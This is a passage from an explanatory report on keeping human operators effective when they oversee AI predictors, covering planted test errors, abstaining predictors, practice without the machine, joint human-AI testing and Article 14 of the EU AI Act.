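| No planted errors | 10 of 100 | 5 of 9,900 |
| 1,000 planted errors | 46 of 100 | 178 of 9,900 |

The operators catch 36 more real errors but reject 173 more correct predictions. This is worthwhile only if a missed error is nearly five times as harmful as a needless rejection, before counting the time spent on 1,000 tests. Baggage screening easily meets that threshold, because a needless rejection usually means opening a bag, while a missed bomb could destroy an aircraft. For a pump, the answer depends on whether rejecting a forecast leads to a second measurement or a shutdown.

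In the model, operators always look at the evidence and change only how much of it they require. If real operators have stopped looking, planted errors may help more than the table shows, because operators who start reading the vibration data again can become better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones.

Language models sometimes invent answers, and Bye tentatively suggests that designers of nuclear control rooms could use this weakness to give operators good and bad advice in random order. Operators would then have to engage with the system instead of watching it passively. Bye calls this a "wild idea" and offers no experiment to support it.

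Planting bad advice to test operators makes the system less trustworthy. If a 99% accurate predictor gave planted bad advice one time in ten, only about 89% of its advice would be right. Operators who caught 80% of the planted errors would still accept 200 of them in every 10,000 pieces of advice, about twice the number of errors the predictor makes on its own. Seeing more errors could also turn people against the predictor, as it did in Dietvorst's experiments. An operator who knows about the tests may also dismiss a surprising but genuine warning as a test.

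An X-ray test avoids most of these problems because the machine reveals the test before anyone acts on it, and screeners can still search the bag. A plant could do the same by testing operators on recorded cases, or by revealing a planted forecast as soon as the operator accepts or rejects it. It should also report the predictor's real accuracy separately, so that operators don't count planted errors against it.

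### Predictors that abstain

A predictor can also withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it is right 95% of the time, and so makes 500 errors in 10,000 predictions. It withholds its answer in the 1,000 cases where it is least certain, which contain 300 of those errors. The other 9,000 contain 200 errors, so their accuracy is 97.8%.

When a predictor abstains on 1,000 uncertain cases, the plant's operators still have to decide them. If the predictor would have been right in 70% of these cases, it would have made 300 errors. If operators working alone are right in 80%, they make 200 errors, and abstaining helps. If they are right in only 60%, they make 400, and the plant would have been better off using the predictor's answers. The cases that confuse a predictor often confuse people too, so designers need to measure how well operators do on them.

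Having the predictor abstain from cases it is likely to get wrong works only if it can identify them, and errors made with high confidence still reach operators. Errors among the remaining predictions are rarer than before, so operators may catch a smaller share of them. The display also has to distinguish "no prediction" from "no fault found", or operators may take a missing prediction as reassurance.

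People's reactions to an AI's abstention depend on how expert they think they are. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions with AI advice. Some received advice on every decision. The others received none on two randomly chosen decisions and were told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

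| How people rated their own expertise | Accepted advice from an AI that always advised | Accepted advice from an AI that sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the small fall among less confident people was not. Wolczynski and colleagues think the AI's abstentions gave the self-rated experts a rest from weighing its advice against their own opinion. When the AI always gave advice, the experts became less willing to accept it over time, although it was always sound.

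Abstention may therefore reduce *o* among confident users, who are especially likely to reject good advice. The experiment couldn't measure any effect on *d* because the AI never gave wrong advice. Accepting the advice also didn't always improve a decision, because each problem had two good answers and the AI advised people who had already chosen one to switch to the other.

### Regular practice without the machine

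To preserve operators' skill, a plant could switch off the forecasts for a two-hour session each month and have operators diagnose pumps from the raw readings. This would take 24 hours a year, about 1.3% of an operator's 1,800 working hours. If the predictor failed once every 10,000 working hours, an operator without these sessions would practise only about once every five and a half years.

Training sessions should focus on diagnostic skill, which seems to fade sooner than manual skill. They should also include difficult cases, since easy ones would do little to prepare operators to take over during a plant disturbance.

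People who practise on live cases give up the predictor's help, so a doctor who switches off the AI during a colonoscopy may miss a growth that the software would have marked. Recorded cases and simulators avoid this risk and can show people the right answer immediately, but they may not reproduce the pressure of a real emergency. The argument for regular practice rests mainly on research into how skills fade, so the monthly interval in this example is a guess. A plant could find a better interval by testing operators after different gaps in practice.

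### Testing the person and machine together

All these measures change how people respond to a predictor, so testing the predictor alone can't show whether they work. Morey and colleagues use Joint Activity Testing, in which people work through cases of varying difficulty with and without the AI. The researchers choose some cases where the AI does well, some where it does moderately badly and some where it is badly wrong, and report the team's performance in each group separately.

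An average can hide the most dangerous failures. The invented figures below compare two displays for the same pump predictor over 10,000 forecasts.

| Predictor's output | Forecasts | Wrong decisions with display A | Wrong decisions with display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,500 | 285 | 380 |
| Slightly wrong | 400 | 120 | 100 |
| Badly wrong | 100 | 90 | 30 |
| All | 10,000 | 495 | 510 |

Operators decide correctly 95.1% of the time with display A and 94.9% of the time with display B. But they accept 90% of the badly wrong forecasts with display A and only 30% with display B. Display B is safer if wrong decisions in those cases do more than 1.25 times as much harm as other wrong decisions. Accepting a badly wrong forecast, such as one that a failing pump is healthy, could easily do ten times as much harm.

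Selecting cases also makes testing practical. A random sample would have to contain about 10,000 forecasts to include 100 badly wrong ones, but testers can choose as many of these as they need for a joint test. An analyst can then multiply the error rate for each group of cases by how often those cases occur in normal operation, so that the extra AI failures in the test don't exaggerate the harm.

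Asking users whether the AI helps is no substitute for measuring their performance. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they had finished 20% faster.

Joint tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone, take expertise to plan, and can't cover every situation. Morey and colleagues warn against simply patching each failure a test reveals, because other failures will remain and the patch may create new ones. They would rather use the tests to find out whether people can recognise an unexpected AI failure and recover from it. HFES similarly wants developers of safety-critical AI to show that operators can detect a failure and take over in time, even when they are distracted or their attention has faded.

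A joint test can also reveal people's mental models of the AI, meaning how they think it works and where they think it goes wrong. Operators who know that a pump predictor is poor at detecting leaks can focus their checks on leaks, but if they know only that it is 95% accurate, they have to spread their checks over everything. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared how different patterns of AI errors affect human-AI teams.

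Other recent experiments show that people don't always form accurate mental models from experience. Many of Li and Steyvers's participants never learned to use confidence scores that were higher when the AI was more likely to be wrong, and Tan, Xu and colleagues found that people were worse at noticing a decline in performance when it occurred in the more reliable aid. A plant could test for such problems by asking operators to predict which forecasts will be wrong before showing them the results.

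### Article 14 and awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

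These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment and some safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

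The main objection is that knowing about a bias does little to remove it. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) argues that self-awareness is not enough for experts who assess mental health for courts, and that they need structured external safeguards. Skitka's results partly support this, because the lesson on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The students also took the test right after the lesson, so the benefit may be smaller for someone who took a course two years ago.

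Article 14 requires more than awareness. It also requires that people be able to override or stop a system, which is a real safeguard if they know when to do so. But the article sets no minimum detection rate. Morey and colleagues complain that it calls for human oversight without examining how AI affects the overseer's decisions. Bye asks when anyone can say that the oversight requirement has been met, and whether oversight is possible without insight.

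When an AI system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the article also normally requires at least two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member made no difference, but the two students shared a screen and one was also doing arithmetic. Separate checks should work better if the second person doesn't know what the first decided. But the AI's answer can still mislead both people in the same way if they see it before they look at the evidence.
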